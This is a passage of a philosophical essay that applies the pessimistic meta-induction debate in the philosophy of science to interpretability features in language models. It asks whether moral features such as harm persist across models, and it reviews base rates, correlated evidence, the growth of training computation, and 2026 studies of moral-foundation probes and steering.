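Lewis says that testing whether past turnover predicts future turnover would require a survey of past theories of every kind, true and false, successful and unsuccessful. Magnus and Callender doubt that anyone could do this, since there is no neutral way to count theories. It is unclear, for example, how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were. Saatsi also worries about which false and unsuccessful theories to include. We could include only those proposed by eminent scientists, or all those published in journals, and the more we include, the more reliable success will look as a sign of truth.

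Part of the survey is feasible for features. A sparse autoencoder lists candidates, including useless ones, and a researcher can pick some at random, delete each one and measure the effect. For undisputed properties, such as being in French, the researcher can then check whether the feature tracks the property in new text.

Saatsi's worry remains, though, because the list depends on the dictionary. In the bad test, 450 of the 500 features that don't track are useful. If a larger dictionary adds 9,000 entries that neither track anything nor help the model, the rate of false alarms falls from 90 per cent to under 5 (450 out of 9,500), and the test looks excellent. But 450 of the 925 useful features still don't track. That proportion matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a useful harm feature than the rate of false alarms does, so a pessimist can fairly insist on it.

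Magnus and Callender think the base rate creates a dilemma for realists. If realists already know roughly how many present theories are true, they don't need the no-miracles argument. If they don't know, the argument requires them to assume that many are true, which is what their opponents deny. Further tests won't help much either, because a true theory never shows any further sign of being true, whereas an infected patient eventually develops symptoms.

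The dilemma is less severe for a feature such as one for French, because people who read French can provide the further test. A researcher could measure the base rate for features like this and apply it to moral ones, but would have to assume that the two kinds are alike in the relevant way. The pessimist makes the same assumption when projecting from lost grammatical features to present moral ones.

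A general base rate may also not apply. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, defends the realist by pointing out that the base rate objection assumes theories are drawn at random from a population, which the no-miracles argument doesn't involve. Likewise, researchers usually find a harm feature by searching with sentences about harm, not by drawing dictionary entries at random, so the proportion of all entries that track something may be weak evidence about whether that feature does.

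Magnus and Callender advise giving up "wholesale" arguments about all successful theories in favour of "retail" ones about particular things. Physicists came to believe in atoms because of particular experiments, not because of an argument that most theories about atoms turn out to be true. Testing one harm feature on sentences that separate injuries from violent words provides a retail argument.

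### Ten thousand features in ten models

Even a careful survey of ten models with 1,000 features each may provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent cases would, because features in the same model share a tokenizer, training text and a random starting point. If the developer changes the tokenizer, hundreds of features that combined fragments of words may disappear together.

Statisticians allow for this with the formula

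effective number of cases = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of features, m is the number in each model, and ρ is the correlation between the fates of two features in the same model. If ρ is 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9, so the 10,000 features are worth about 99 independent ones. If 30 per cent of them disappeared, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points instead of 0.9.

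The figure of 0.1 is invented, but a correlation of only 0.01 would still reduce the 10,000 cases to about 910. Studying more features hardly helps. With ρ at 0.1, ten models with a million features each would be equivalent to only 100 independent cases, while 20 models with 1,000 features each would be equivalent to 198. These figures also assume that the models are independent, which successive releases from one developer probably aren't. A pessimist can reply that the argument doesn't need a precise rate, since losing even 21 per cent of useful features would be a lot. That is reasonable as long as the ten models surveyed are unrelated, and not versions of the same model.

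Ruhmkorff, in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, raises an objection based on a different kind of dependence. Rival theories of the same phenomenon exclude one another, so if only a limited number are plausible, refuting some of them should make us more confident in those that are left. Similarly, if the first five suspects in a murder have alibis, a detective shouldn't conclude that nobody did it, because each alibi makes the remaining suspects more likely to be guilty.

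To show how this works alongside a bad record, Ruhmkorff imagines an urn of 100 balls, one of which is red and stands for the true theory. There is a 10 per cent chance that the red ball leaked out before the first draw. The probability that it leaked rises to 18 per cent after 50 white balls are drawn and to 53 per cent after 90. So repeated failure gives some reason to think that the true theory was never among the candidates. But fewer balls are also left, and by my calculation the chance that the next ball is red rises from 0.9 per cent at the start to 4.7 per cent after 90 white ones.

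This reply is much weaker for separately trained networks. Scientists who refute a theory usually remember doing so, but a new network starts from random parameters and can learn the same proxy for harm as the last one. This is like putting each ball back before drawing again. The chance of red then never rises, and after 90 white balls it has fallen to about 0.8 per cent. The reply works better for checkpoints of one training run, where each step moves the parameters away from whatever raises the penalty. It can also work across models if developers discover the proxy and change the training text to correct it.

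### Growth

Even a bigger survey couldn't include models that nobody has trained yet. Magnus and Callender compare the historical record to a second urn filled with half the balls from the first. We can learn about the first urn by drawing from the second only if both contain the same mixture, and a realist will deny that past and present theories have the same mixture.

Fahrbach gives a reason to believe this. For about 300 years, the number of scientific articles published annually has doubled every 15 to 22 years. Scientists have done at least 80 per cent of their work, measured by articles, since 1950. They abandoned every theory on Laudan's list during the first 5 per cent. Fahrbach thinks we should weight the history of science by the amount of work done instead of by years, because more work generally means more and better tests. Weighted this way, most of that history is a period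 in which the best theories, such as the theory that bacteria and viruses cause infectious diseases, have hardly changed.

His formula for the share of all work done during the last n doublings is

share = 1 − 1/2ⁿ

If output doubles every 20 years, the last 40 years account for 1 − 1/4, or 75 per cent, of all output so far. The same formula applies to any steady exponential growth. If the computation used to train language models grows fivefold each year, the latest year accounts for 1 − 1/5, or 80 per cent, of all the computation so far, and everything more than three years old accounts for 0.8 per cent. On this view, the features that small models lost a few years ago are like the theories on Laudan's list, and are weak evidence about current models.

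Optimists could have used the same formula to dismiss all earlier models last year, or the year before, because with steady growth the latest year always contains 80 per cent of the total. Fahrbach calls this the objection from the past in a later paper, *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*. A realist in 1900 could have said that the theories of the day were far more successful than the ones already refuted, and some of the best theories of 1900 were refuted later. In *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, Wray (2018) similarly accuses such realists of tacitly appealing to "epistemic privilege", the idea that our own position in history is special.

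Fahrbach answers that the realist of 1900 was reasoning from a lower level of success. He argues that the best theories have recently gained so much evidence that they are far more successful than any refuted theory was. This difference is relevant, but he recognises that realists must then explain why today's level of success should be enough for truth, when theories might not reach the required level for another century. Optimists about features face the same question. Nobody knows how well a model must predict text before its harm feature tracks harm, or whether better prediction would ever be enough.

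Computation is also a questionable measure of success. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the larger Gemma model had several times as many parameters as the smaller one, but its average penalty was only slightly lower. Weighting the two models by computation would make the smaller one look almost irrelevant, while weighting them by how well they predict would make them nearly equal. (The truth may be somewhere in between, because a small fall in the average penalty can come from a large improvement on text that is rare and difficult.)

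The comparison with science fails most clearly on stability. Fahrbach's argument requires that the best theories survived the recent period. In science, the last 80 per cent of the work covers more than half a century, which is long enough for experiments to refute a theory. If computation grows fivefold a year, the last 80 per cent of it covers only one year. Many of the models trained in that year won't have a successor yet, so we can't tell whether their features will persist. Growth therefore gives us a reason to distrust the old evidence of turnover, but no new evidence of persistence.

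A trend would be more useful than either. Suppose researchers measured the share of useful features lost at each step in a long series of models, and found that it fell from 40 per cent to 30, then 20, then 12 as the models' predictions improved. It would be a mistake to project the average of 25.5 per cent to the next model. If the share instead stayed near 30 per cent, the optimist's appeal to growth would be much less convincing.

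### Facts that would justify the projection

Sometimes a few cases are enough for an induction. If some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, we can conclude that all samples do. But we can't melt a few candles and conclude that all wax melts at the same temperature. The two arguments have the same form, so their form can't explain why only the first is good. The philosopher John Norton's material theory of induction attributes the difference to facts about the subject. Samples of an element share their physical properties, while samples of wax need not.

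*Historical Inductions Meet the Material Theory* (Shech, 2018) uses that theory to reject the pessimistic induction. Park (2021) summarises the argument in a handout of the same title. Shech looks for a fact that would make scientific theories alike enough to generalise about, as samples of bismuth are, and finds none. A shared scientific method won't do, because the term covers many different methods, and scientists' personal traits vary too much. Realists deny that successful theories all owe their success to something other than truth, and establishing that they do would take another induction of the kind in dispute.

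Language models are more alike than scientists are, because most developers train transformers to predict text with the same loss function and much of the same internet text. As a result, if violent words and injuries always occurred together in the training text, a feature for either would reduce the loss by the same amount, and training would not favour the feature that tracks injury in either earlier or later models.

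Some projection from past turnover is justified, because we should expect models of any size to be at risk of learning a proxy for a property when the training text doesn't separate the two. But this doesn't justify projecting a specific figure, such as 30 per cent. That figure would depend on how often the text separates them, which a developer can change by adding, for example, several million accident reports that describe harm in mild language. Nor does it justify treating all features alike, since a detector for word fragments may have little in common with a feature for harm.

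The material theory does allow narrower inductions, and Ruhmkorff gives an example from medicine. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis followed up clinical studies that other researchers had cited more than 1,000 times. Later, more powerful studies contradicted 16 per cent of them and found effects less than half as large in another 16 per cent. Nobody had properly retested 24 per cent, so about 41 per cent of the retested studies failed to hold up. Ruhmkorff thinks this justifies some distrust of the next study of the same kind. The studies came from a single period, 1990 to 2003, in which methods changed little, and Ioannidis could identify likely causes of the failures, such as smaller samples. The studies that failed had a median of 624 participants, compared with 2,165 for those that held up.

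An induction about moral features could do the same by covering one kind of feature in models with similar designs and training, and identifying a cause of failure that present models share. The easiest version to support might be about researchers' labels. If researchers had named 50 features after testing each on a few hundred sentences from one source, and 20 of the names had failed on sentences from other sources, we should be cautious about the next name based on the same sort of test. If that name were "harm", the earlier failures would be a good reason to doubt that the feature represents harm, though they wouldn't show that the model lacks a feature for harm.

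Ruhmkorff also argues that the general pessimistic induction undermines itself, because it uses induction, a scientific method, to discredit conclusions scientists reached by such methods. This objection doesn't apply to pessimism about features, because a researcher who counts lost features relies on statistics, which can be reliable even if no language model has ever tracked harm.

A good induction may not always need a local fact to support it. Peden (2021), in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, discusses Richard Dawid's challenge, a case in which certain inductions seem reasonable although no such fact supports them. If Dawid is right, a pessimist could sometimes project a past rate of turnover without being able to say why it should continue. But the other objections would still apply, and the pessimist would still have to choose what to project.

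That choice can turn the argument from pessimistic to optimistic. In *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, Gyenis (2025) argues that the history of physics supports an optimistic induction as well as the pessimistic one. Roughly, later theories have preserved the observable distinctions that earlier theories drew. If two regions of space and time differ observably according to the old theory, they also differ according to the new one, even if the new theory posits entirely different things there.

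A researcher could test the same idea on features by listing pairs of passages that an old model's features distinguish and counting how many the new model's features still distinguish. The features might change a great deal while nearly all the distinctions survived, for example if the new model replaced a "dog" feature with features for individual breeds. A pessimist could accept this result and still object that preserving a distinction between violent and mild words doesn't help anyone detect harm.

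### Unconceived alternatives

Stanford has a version of the argument that depends less on counting false theories. Scientists often choose a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if they have already thought of the true theory. Stanford argues that they repeatedly hadn't. Nobody in the eighteenth century had thought of general relativity, though it would have fitted the evidence they had for Newton's theory of gravity. If scientists have regularly failed to think of good alternatives, today's scientists are probably missing some too. This argument relies on a limit in scientists themselves rather than on how often their theories failed, and human minds haven't changed much since Newton, so it seems more likely to satisfy Norton.

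Ruhmkorff replies that the record shows, at most, that individual scientists are bad at noticing alternatives when they exist. It doesn't show that our present theories have alternatives, and a scientific community may notice what its members miss. Shech similarly objects that whether another theory fits the evidence is a question of logic, which we can't answer with facts about human minds. If we assume that another theory always fits, the argument no longer relies on history. Park finds this the weakest part of Shech's paper and doesn't see why a fact about what is possible couldn't support an induction as well as any other fact.

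The nearest equivalent of an unconceived alternative in a network is a feature that would predict the training text just as well as the present one, but that training happened not to produce. Researchers, unlike historians, can find out whether such alternatives exist. They could train the same model ten times on the same text, changing only the random starting parameters, and locate the harm feature in each. Suppose the ten models predict equally well, and their harm features respond alike to ordinary news reports but differently to sentences about surgery and insults. Then several different features can succeed on the training text, and when two of them classify a sentence differently, at most one can be correct about whether it describes harm. That would be direct evidence of what Ruhmkorff says Stanford's history leaves out.

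Agreement among the ten would prove less, because they would all share an architecture and an objective, either of which could limit every model in the same way. Fu and colleagues found such a limit when their LSTM failed to learn a readable last digit until they added residual connections. Someone who had trained only the original LSTM, even many times, could have concluded that the text didn't contain enough information. The objective imposes a limit too, since it rewards predicting what people write, and a feature for what people *call* wrong may predict that as well as a feature for what is wrong.

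So a fixed architecture and objective do provide something like the cognitive limits that Stanford needs, in a form that is easier to study. If every new model has the same limits, we should expect it to learn many of the same features as the last, including the same proxies. That gives the pessimist a reason to doubt that the features track what they seem to, but it is also a reason to expect less turnover. If developers change the architecture or the objective, more features may well change, but the old limits may no longer apply, and then we couldn't justify applying a failure rate measured under them to the new models.

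## The record of moral concepts in language models

The pessimist's fourth premise is that the moral features of present models are relevantly like the features earlier models lost. The clearest losses so far are narrow, such as a detector for regular plurals that one Pythia model stopped using. A harm feature may have little in common with a plural detector, so the best evidence would be a history of moral features. Nobody seems to have put one together, but four studies from 2026 supply parts of it.

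Three of them use Moral Foundations Theory to divide up morality. According to this theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham helped develop, people's moral judgements draw on innate concerns with care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in a later addition, liberty. The theory also predicts that these concerns fall into two groups, because care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people into communities.

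### Six directions and what they share

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of the six foundations to distinguish 32 sentences about that foundation from 32 neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic. The cosines between the six resulting directions measure how closely they align. Cosines close to 1 would mean that the model has a single direction for moral text of any kind, while cosines close to 0 would mean that the six directions have nothing in common.

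The result was in between, with an average cosine of 0.26 (an angle of about 75 degrees) at a typical middle layer of OLMo-2 1B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The same method gave 0.013, almost exactly a right angle, for six non-moral concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic). The non-moral probes classified sentences just as well as the moral ones, so bad probes don't explain the lower cosine. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, had almost the same moral geometry as OLMo-2 1B.

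So the foundations share something that the other six concepts don't, but this is less impressive than a twentyfold difference makes it sound. Care and fairness are both kinds of moral concern, whereas tense and topic aren't two kinds of anything in particular. Probes for six different sports would probably share a direction too. The shared part might also be emotional, since sentences about cruelty and betrayal tend to be upsetting. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and describes the missing control, a set of emotional but non-moral sentences with their own neutral partners. (Sentiment was one of the six non-moral concepts, but a single emotional concept can't show what several would have in common.)

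The choice of neutral sentences also matters a great deal. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral concepts using one shared set of neutral sentences, instead of a separate set for each, the average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the figure for moral concepts.

For a history of features, the most useful part of the study follows OLMo-2 1B through its early training:

| Training step | Average cosine | Probe accuracy |
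|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

The directions move towards one another while the model is learning to represent moral text, and then slowly separate. In the finished model the figure for the same layers is about 0.26, so the drift seems to continue. There is no sudden break of the kind that would support the pessimistic induction. In an earlier version of the analysis, the average jumped between 0.28 and 0.38, with spikes at checkpoints that were multiples of 5,000. This could have been mistaken for the model repeatedly reorganising its moral concepts, but the jumps came from the random numbers used in training the probes and disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson fixed the seed.

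A steady average angle between the six directions can't show that any particular feature persisted. The average would stay the same if all six rotated together, or if care and loyalty swapped directions.

It is also uncertain whether the model itself organizes moral concepts along these six directions. They didn't form the two groups that the theory predicts, and the most common pairing was care with sanctity, which belong to different groups. This is weak evidence against the theory, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so the predicted split would fit best by chance one time in ten. A stronger reason for doubt is that when a program clustered the 7B model's activations on moral sentences without seeing the labels, the clusters hardly matched the foundations. The best agreement was 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match. Probes based on a rival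 theory of morality might have worked equally well.

The study also uses little data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the 240 sentence pairs from handwritten examples, and only eight pairs per foundation were held out for testing. A probe that gets all 16 of those sentences right could still have a true accuracy of about 79 per cent. The study has one author and covers one developer's models. Reblitz-Richardson repeated part of it with 30 short scenarios that psychologists had written and tested on people. The directions from the two sets of text agreed only slightly, with cosines from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. Because all the moral directions overlap, some of that agreement would exist even if the two "authority" directions shared nothing specific to authority.

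Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, gave such directions a harder test by applying them to text that nobody wrote for the purpose. They studied seven base models and their seven instruction-tuned versions, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They computed directions for five foundations (leaving out liberty) from about 200 short scenarios each, and used them to score Reddit posts that people had labelled. For comparison, they also included breaches of convention, like turning up to a wedding in pyjamas. These are a better control than neutral text because people disapprove of them as well as of moral violations.

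Every base model separated all five foundations from the comparison group, but only weakly. Authority stood out most. A random authority post typically had a 61 per cent chance of scoring higher than a random item from the comparison group, where guessing would give 50. For loyalty, the chance was 56 per cent. Both figures come from whichever layer worked best. A direction that is almost perfect on matched pairs of sentences may therefore poorly predict what people on Reddit consider disloyal.

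### What post-training does

Yu and colleagues found the directions in base models, so training on text is enough to produce them. Post-training then changed them in ways that depended on the developer. It made care stand out more in Llama 3.1 8B, by 0.35 of a standard deviation, and sanctity stand out more in Mistral 7B, by 0.25. In Qwen2.5 7B, it made all five foundations stand out less, by 0.09 to 0.34. Llama 3.1 70B hardly changed.

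Some features may look weaker only because they moved to another layer, since the researchers measured each change at the layer where the base model had separated the posts best. They also found that in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the sparse autoencoder features closest to the moral directions were mainly about fairness and loyalty, while in the instruction-tuned version they were mainly about care and sanctity. But the two versions had different types of feature dictionaries, which other researchers had trained on different text. Dictionaries for a single model can differ this much, so instruction tuning may not explain the difference.

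Steering provides the better evidence that something changed. Yu and colleagues added each foundation's direction to a model's activations while it filled in a questionnaire about moral attitudes. In 68 of 70 cases, the model's agreement with that foundation's statements rose and fell steadily with the amount added. Post-training made Llama 3.1 8B more than three times as responsive to steering and Mistral 7B about 20 times as responsive, but it made the four Qwen models two to four times less responsive.

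That is a fairly good case of restructuring, since the feature survives but its influence on the answers changes. It doesn't help the pessimist much, though. Whether post-training strengthens or weakens the feature depends on who did the training, so the change gives no reason to think the newer version is closer to the truth. If post-training strengthened moral features in every family, one could argue that the older versions had been crude and the newer ones were more accurate. Steering also shows only that a direction can change a model's answers, not that the model normally relies on it. Reblitz-Richardson deleted directions in OLMo-2 7B and saw some effect on the model's continuations, but did not delete random directions for comparison.

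Another group, Li, Teng and Wang (2026), found in *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* that post-training made almost no difference to how models represented virtue and vice. Within each model family, they compared base models with instruction-tuned ones and with guard models, which developers train to screen text for safety. Both groups tested Llama 3.1 8B, so their choice of models doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

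The two results are compatible because they concern different distinctions. Yu and colleagues examined the separation between moral and conventional matters, while Li and colleagues examined the separation between care and harm. Post-training could move both kindness and cruelty further from dress codes without moving them further from each other.

### Why larger models can look both better and no better

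Li and colleagues make the strongest claim about size. They examined 23 models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters and concluded that models of every size are "morally indifferent", meaning that they fail to represent basic moral distinctions internally.

Their standard was a large collection of ordinary people's judgements about everyday actions. They scored each action for the relevant virtue or vice by multiplying how good or bad one person judged it to be by how many people that person expected to agree. For example, one worker rated "doing something that causes other people to lose trust in you" as −1 on a scale from −2 to 2 and put agreement at 3 out of 4, so the action scores ½ × ¾, or 0.375, for betrayal.

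They then averaged a model's activations over the most typical examples of each virtue and each vice, and measured the cosine between the two averages. In most models, opposites such as loyalty and betrayal pointed in rather similar directions, and the cosine was often above 0.5 in the middle layers. The exception was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b family, where the cosines were between −0.38 and −0.03. Size doesn't explain the exception, because the largest model in the study, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, did not share it.

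A high cosine between two averages is weaker evidence of confusion than it appears, however. Loyalty and betrayal are both about friends, promises and secrets. Suppose a model had only two activations, one for whether a sentence is about this subject and one for whether the person behaved well. Typical loyalty might be (3, 1) and typical betrayal (3, −1). The cosine between them is

(3 × 3 + 1 × −1) / (√10 × √10) = 8/10 = 0.8

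But the second activation separates them perfectly. By this measure, a model would appear insensitive to the verdict simply because it represents the topic more strongly.

Li and colleagues tested this more directly with probes that predicted the human scores from the activations. The best probe, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, explained only 26 per cent of the variation, which suggests that fine moral gradations are hard to read. But they kept only actions that a single person had judged, and one person's opinion of how bad something is contains a lot of noise that no model could predict.

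Their measure is also unfair to large models. They used the adjusted R², which lowers a probe's score according to the number of activations it can draw on:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − d − 1)

Here n is the number of test actions and d the number of activations. Suppose that n is 10,000 and that probes on two models both explain 45 per cent of the variation. If the smaller model has 1,024 activations, its adjusted score is 0.39. If the larger has 4,096, its score is 0.07. The adjustment exists to correct for overfitting when a probe is scored on its own training data, and there is little reason to apply it to actions that the probe hasn't seen. So the failure of larger models to score higher may be partly an artefact. (In the last layers of the largest gpt-oss model the adjusted score fell as low as −50,000, which looks more like a probe that has broken down than like a model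 without morals.)

The results from the other groups don't show much improvement with size either. In OLMo-2 7B, Reblitz-Richardson found an average cosine between foundations of 0.19 to 0.24, depending on the layer, compared with 0.22 to 0.27 in the 1B model. The theory's two groups also didn't appear in the larger model. Only 110 of its 192 combinations of foundation and layer passed the study's stability test, which retrained the probes on resampled sentences, so its directions are somewhat uncertain.

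Results on moral dilemmas were similar in the 1B and 7B models. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on scenarios that set two moral foundations against each other, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. In the 1B model, the directions for those two foundations accounted for about 12 per cent of the dilemma's direction, while unrelated pairs of foundations accounted for 4 per cent. In the 7B model, the figures were 9 and 3 per cent. Among the base models that Yu and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5 7B separated the foundations best and was at the bottom of their size range.

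What does improve with size is how closely models' answers match people's. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, put up to 10,000 dilemmas about self-driving cars to 75 configurations of models, with estimated sizes from 0.27 to 1,000 billion parameters. The dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people around the world had made 40 million choices about whom a car should spare. They vary nine factors, including the victims' age, number and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much it changed the probability that a model would spare someone. This gives nine numbers for each model and nine for people, and the distance D between the two lists shrinks as the model's size S grows:

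D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model with ten times as many parameters has a distance about 21 per cent smaller, since 10^(−0.10) is 0.79. Halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounts for half of the variation between models, and release date explained nothing more once Takemoto had allowed for size. But 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so a trend over time would be hard to detect. Models that reason at length before answering were closer to people. The fitted coefficients imply that their distance is about 30 per cent smaller than that of other models at one billion parameters, and 9 per cent smaller at 100 billion.

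These results describe behaviour, and nearly all come from models that had been through post-training, so we can't infer from them which features changed. A smaller distance also isn't necessarily a moral improvement. Participants in the Moral Machine tended to spare high-status people over low-status people, so a model can get closer to them by adopting the same preference.

These findings can all be true together. Suppose a small model and a large one both represent loyalty as (3, 1) and betrayal as (3, −1). The cosine is 0.8 in each, so Li and colleagues would find no progress. The large model's later layers might still make better use of the second activation, which would bring its answers closer to people's, as Takemoto found. The angles Reblitz-Richardson measured needn't change either, since they depend on how the foundations relate to one another, not on how well the model applies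 them.

### Has any model abandoned a moral feature?

None of these studies shows that a later model lost a useful moral feature that an earlier one had. The closest case is Qwen2.5 7B, where all five foundations weakened during post-training, but the features may have moved or become less prominent without disappearing.

The studies don't show persistence either. A new probe, or a new direction computed from averages, can pick out text about each moral foundation at several model sizes, but a larger model could pass that test without using the feature as the smaller one did.

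There are large gaps in the record:

- **Size.** The internal evidence stops at 235 billion parameters, and above 70 billion it comes almost entirely from a single group. Beyond that there is only behaviour, and for closed models such as GPT and Claude the sizes are estimates.
- **Generations.** The studies include Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, but no one has matched moral features between a model and its successor.
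- **Age.** The models that researchers looked inside all date from 2024 or later. A pessimist who wants a record of failure would look first at older and weaker models.
- **Training.** Only OLMo-2 1B has a published history of its moral directions, and the closely spaced checkpoints end at step 36,000.

On the fourth premise, the evidence suggests that moral features are more like the features that last than the ones that are lost. The lost features identified so far were mostly detectors for particular kinds of words, and they faded early in training. Information about moral foundations also appears early, but it is still present in fully trained models of many sizes and from several developers. In Pythia, the features most likely to survive were those whose activity was spread widely over the text, but nobody appears to have measured whether this is true of moral features.

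The pessimist can argue that the moral features resemble the lost ones in another way, because training selected both for prediction and either kind could therefore be a proxy. That is a fair point, but it would hold even if no feature had ever been lost, so the record of turnover doesn't strengthen it.

A defect can also persist across model scale, as it does if Li and colleagues are right that models of nearly every size blur the difference between virtue and vice. A pessimist who accepted their interpretation wouldn't need an induction from lost features, because there would be direct evidence that present features are inadequate. Since defects can persist, a realist shouldn't take much comfort from finding the same moral geometry in a 1B model and a 7B one, especially as models with similar training text are likely to share their mistakes.

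### Moral errors in the training text

A different induction starts from the history of human morality. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Evan Williams, 2015) argues that our society is probably guilty of serious, large-scale wrongdoing without knowing it. Most other societies have been, and it would be surprising if our generation were the first to get everything important right. People who kept slaves or conquered their neighbours often thought they were decent, and were as confident of it as we are.

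Williams adds an argument that doesn't depend on history. We could go badly wrong in many separate ways, such as by being mistaken about which beings matter morally, what we owe to people who are far away or not yet born, or what our policies do. To avoid catastrophe, we have to be right about every such question. If there are 15 of them, and we have an independent 95 per cent chance of being right about each, the chance that we are right about all of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent.

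This argument could be sound even if every model kept every feature of the one before. It applies to language models because they learn about morality from people's writing and may acquire any blind spot the writers share.

How much moral error a model inherits from its training text depends on the feature. Some American newspapers of the 1850s defended slavery and others attacked it. To predict both kinds well, a model trained only on those newspapers would need to represent what each writer condemned. A feature for "this writer thinks it wrong" could be accurate for both abolitionists and slaveholders, and it would contain no moral error because it represents only the writer's opinion. Moral error would enter the model if some part of it treated the most common opinion as correct, or if a developer trained it to give the answers that most people of the time approved of.

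Moral disagreement appears in the text a model learns from, but the catastrophes that worry Williams most are those hardly anybody has noticed, and the text would contain very little evidence of them. If almost no one has ever condemned a practice, a model has few examples to learn from that the practice might be wrong. Like a person, it might still work this out by applying a general principle that people accept, but training does not reward it for doing so unless somebody has written the argument down.

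Larger models would not necessarily avoid inheriting moral errors. Takemoto found that they tend to come closer to people's average preferences, as recorded in an experiment with mostly Western participants. If those preferences are mistaken, a larger model may copy the mistake more faithfully. Developers have a chance to correct an inherited error in post-training, but they live in the same society as everyone else and may well share it.

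The natural reply is that moral history is also a history of progress. We can list past moral catastrophes only because we now recognise them as catastrophes. Someone who says that slaveholding societies were terribly wrong relies on present moral judgement, much as someone who says that caloric doesn't exist relies on present physics. And if people have found and corrected such large errors, moral thinking must be at least somewhat sensitive to the truth. Boyd's account of goodness depends on such progress.

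A pessimist will answer that every society regards its own views as an improvement. A slaveholder in 1850 could also have told a story of moral progress that ended with himself. So the reply needs signs of progress other than agreement with us, and the case of slavery suggests some. Defenders of slavery relied on false factual claims about the people they enslaved, had money at stake in the conclusion, and mostly refused to listen to the people who were best placed to tell them what slavery was like. A change of view is more likely to be an improvement if it comes from correcting factual errors, removing a conflict of interest and hearing from the victims, whichever view we started with.

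Williams can accept nearly all of this. He thinks we are right about slavery, and he wants us to put more effort into finding our remaining mistakes, which would be pointless if moral inquiry never worked. He concludes only that we are probably wrong about *something* important. In the example with 15 questions, we have probably made at least one serious error, even though each answer is 95 per cent likely to be right. So his argument is a good reason to doubt that a model's moral outlook is free of large mistakes, but a much weaker reason to doubt any one of its moral features.

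The pessimistic induction is even weaker for harm, because many of the worst moral errors in history were about whose suffering counted. Slaveholders knew that whipping hurt people and used it for that reason. Their concept of pain was probably close to ours, but they were wrong about how much the pain of enslaved people mattered, and some also persuaded themselves that enslaved people felt less of it. If a model's features follow the same pattern, its injury feature could be accurate even if its judgements about wrongness reflect the prejudices of its time.

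Researchers could test whether a large moral error, the acceptance of slavery, also affected the concept of harm. They could train one model on writing from before 1800 and another, with the same design and amount of text, on writing from the late nineteenth century, then give both the same descriptions of injuries, changing only who the victim is. If the injury feature responded equally to enslaved and free victims in both models, while the wrongness feature changed between them, the error would not have affected the concept of harm. If the earlier model's injury feature responded less to enslaved victims, the error would have affected that concept too. Researchers could run the same comparison on a current model with a person, a pig and a fish as the victims, although we don't yet have the hindsight to say which response is mistaken.
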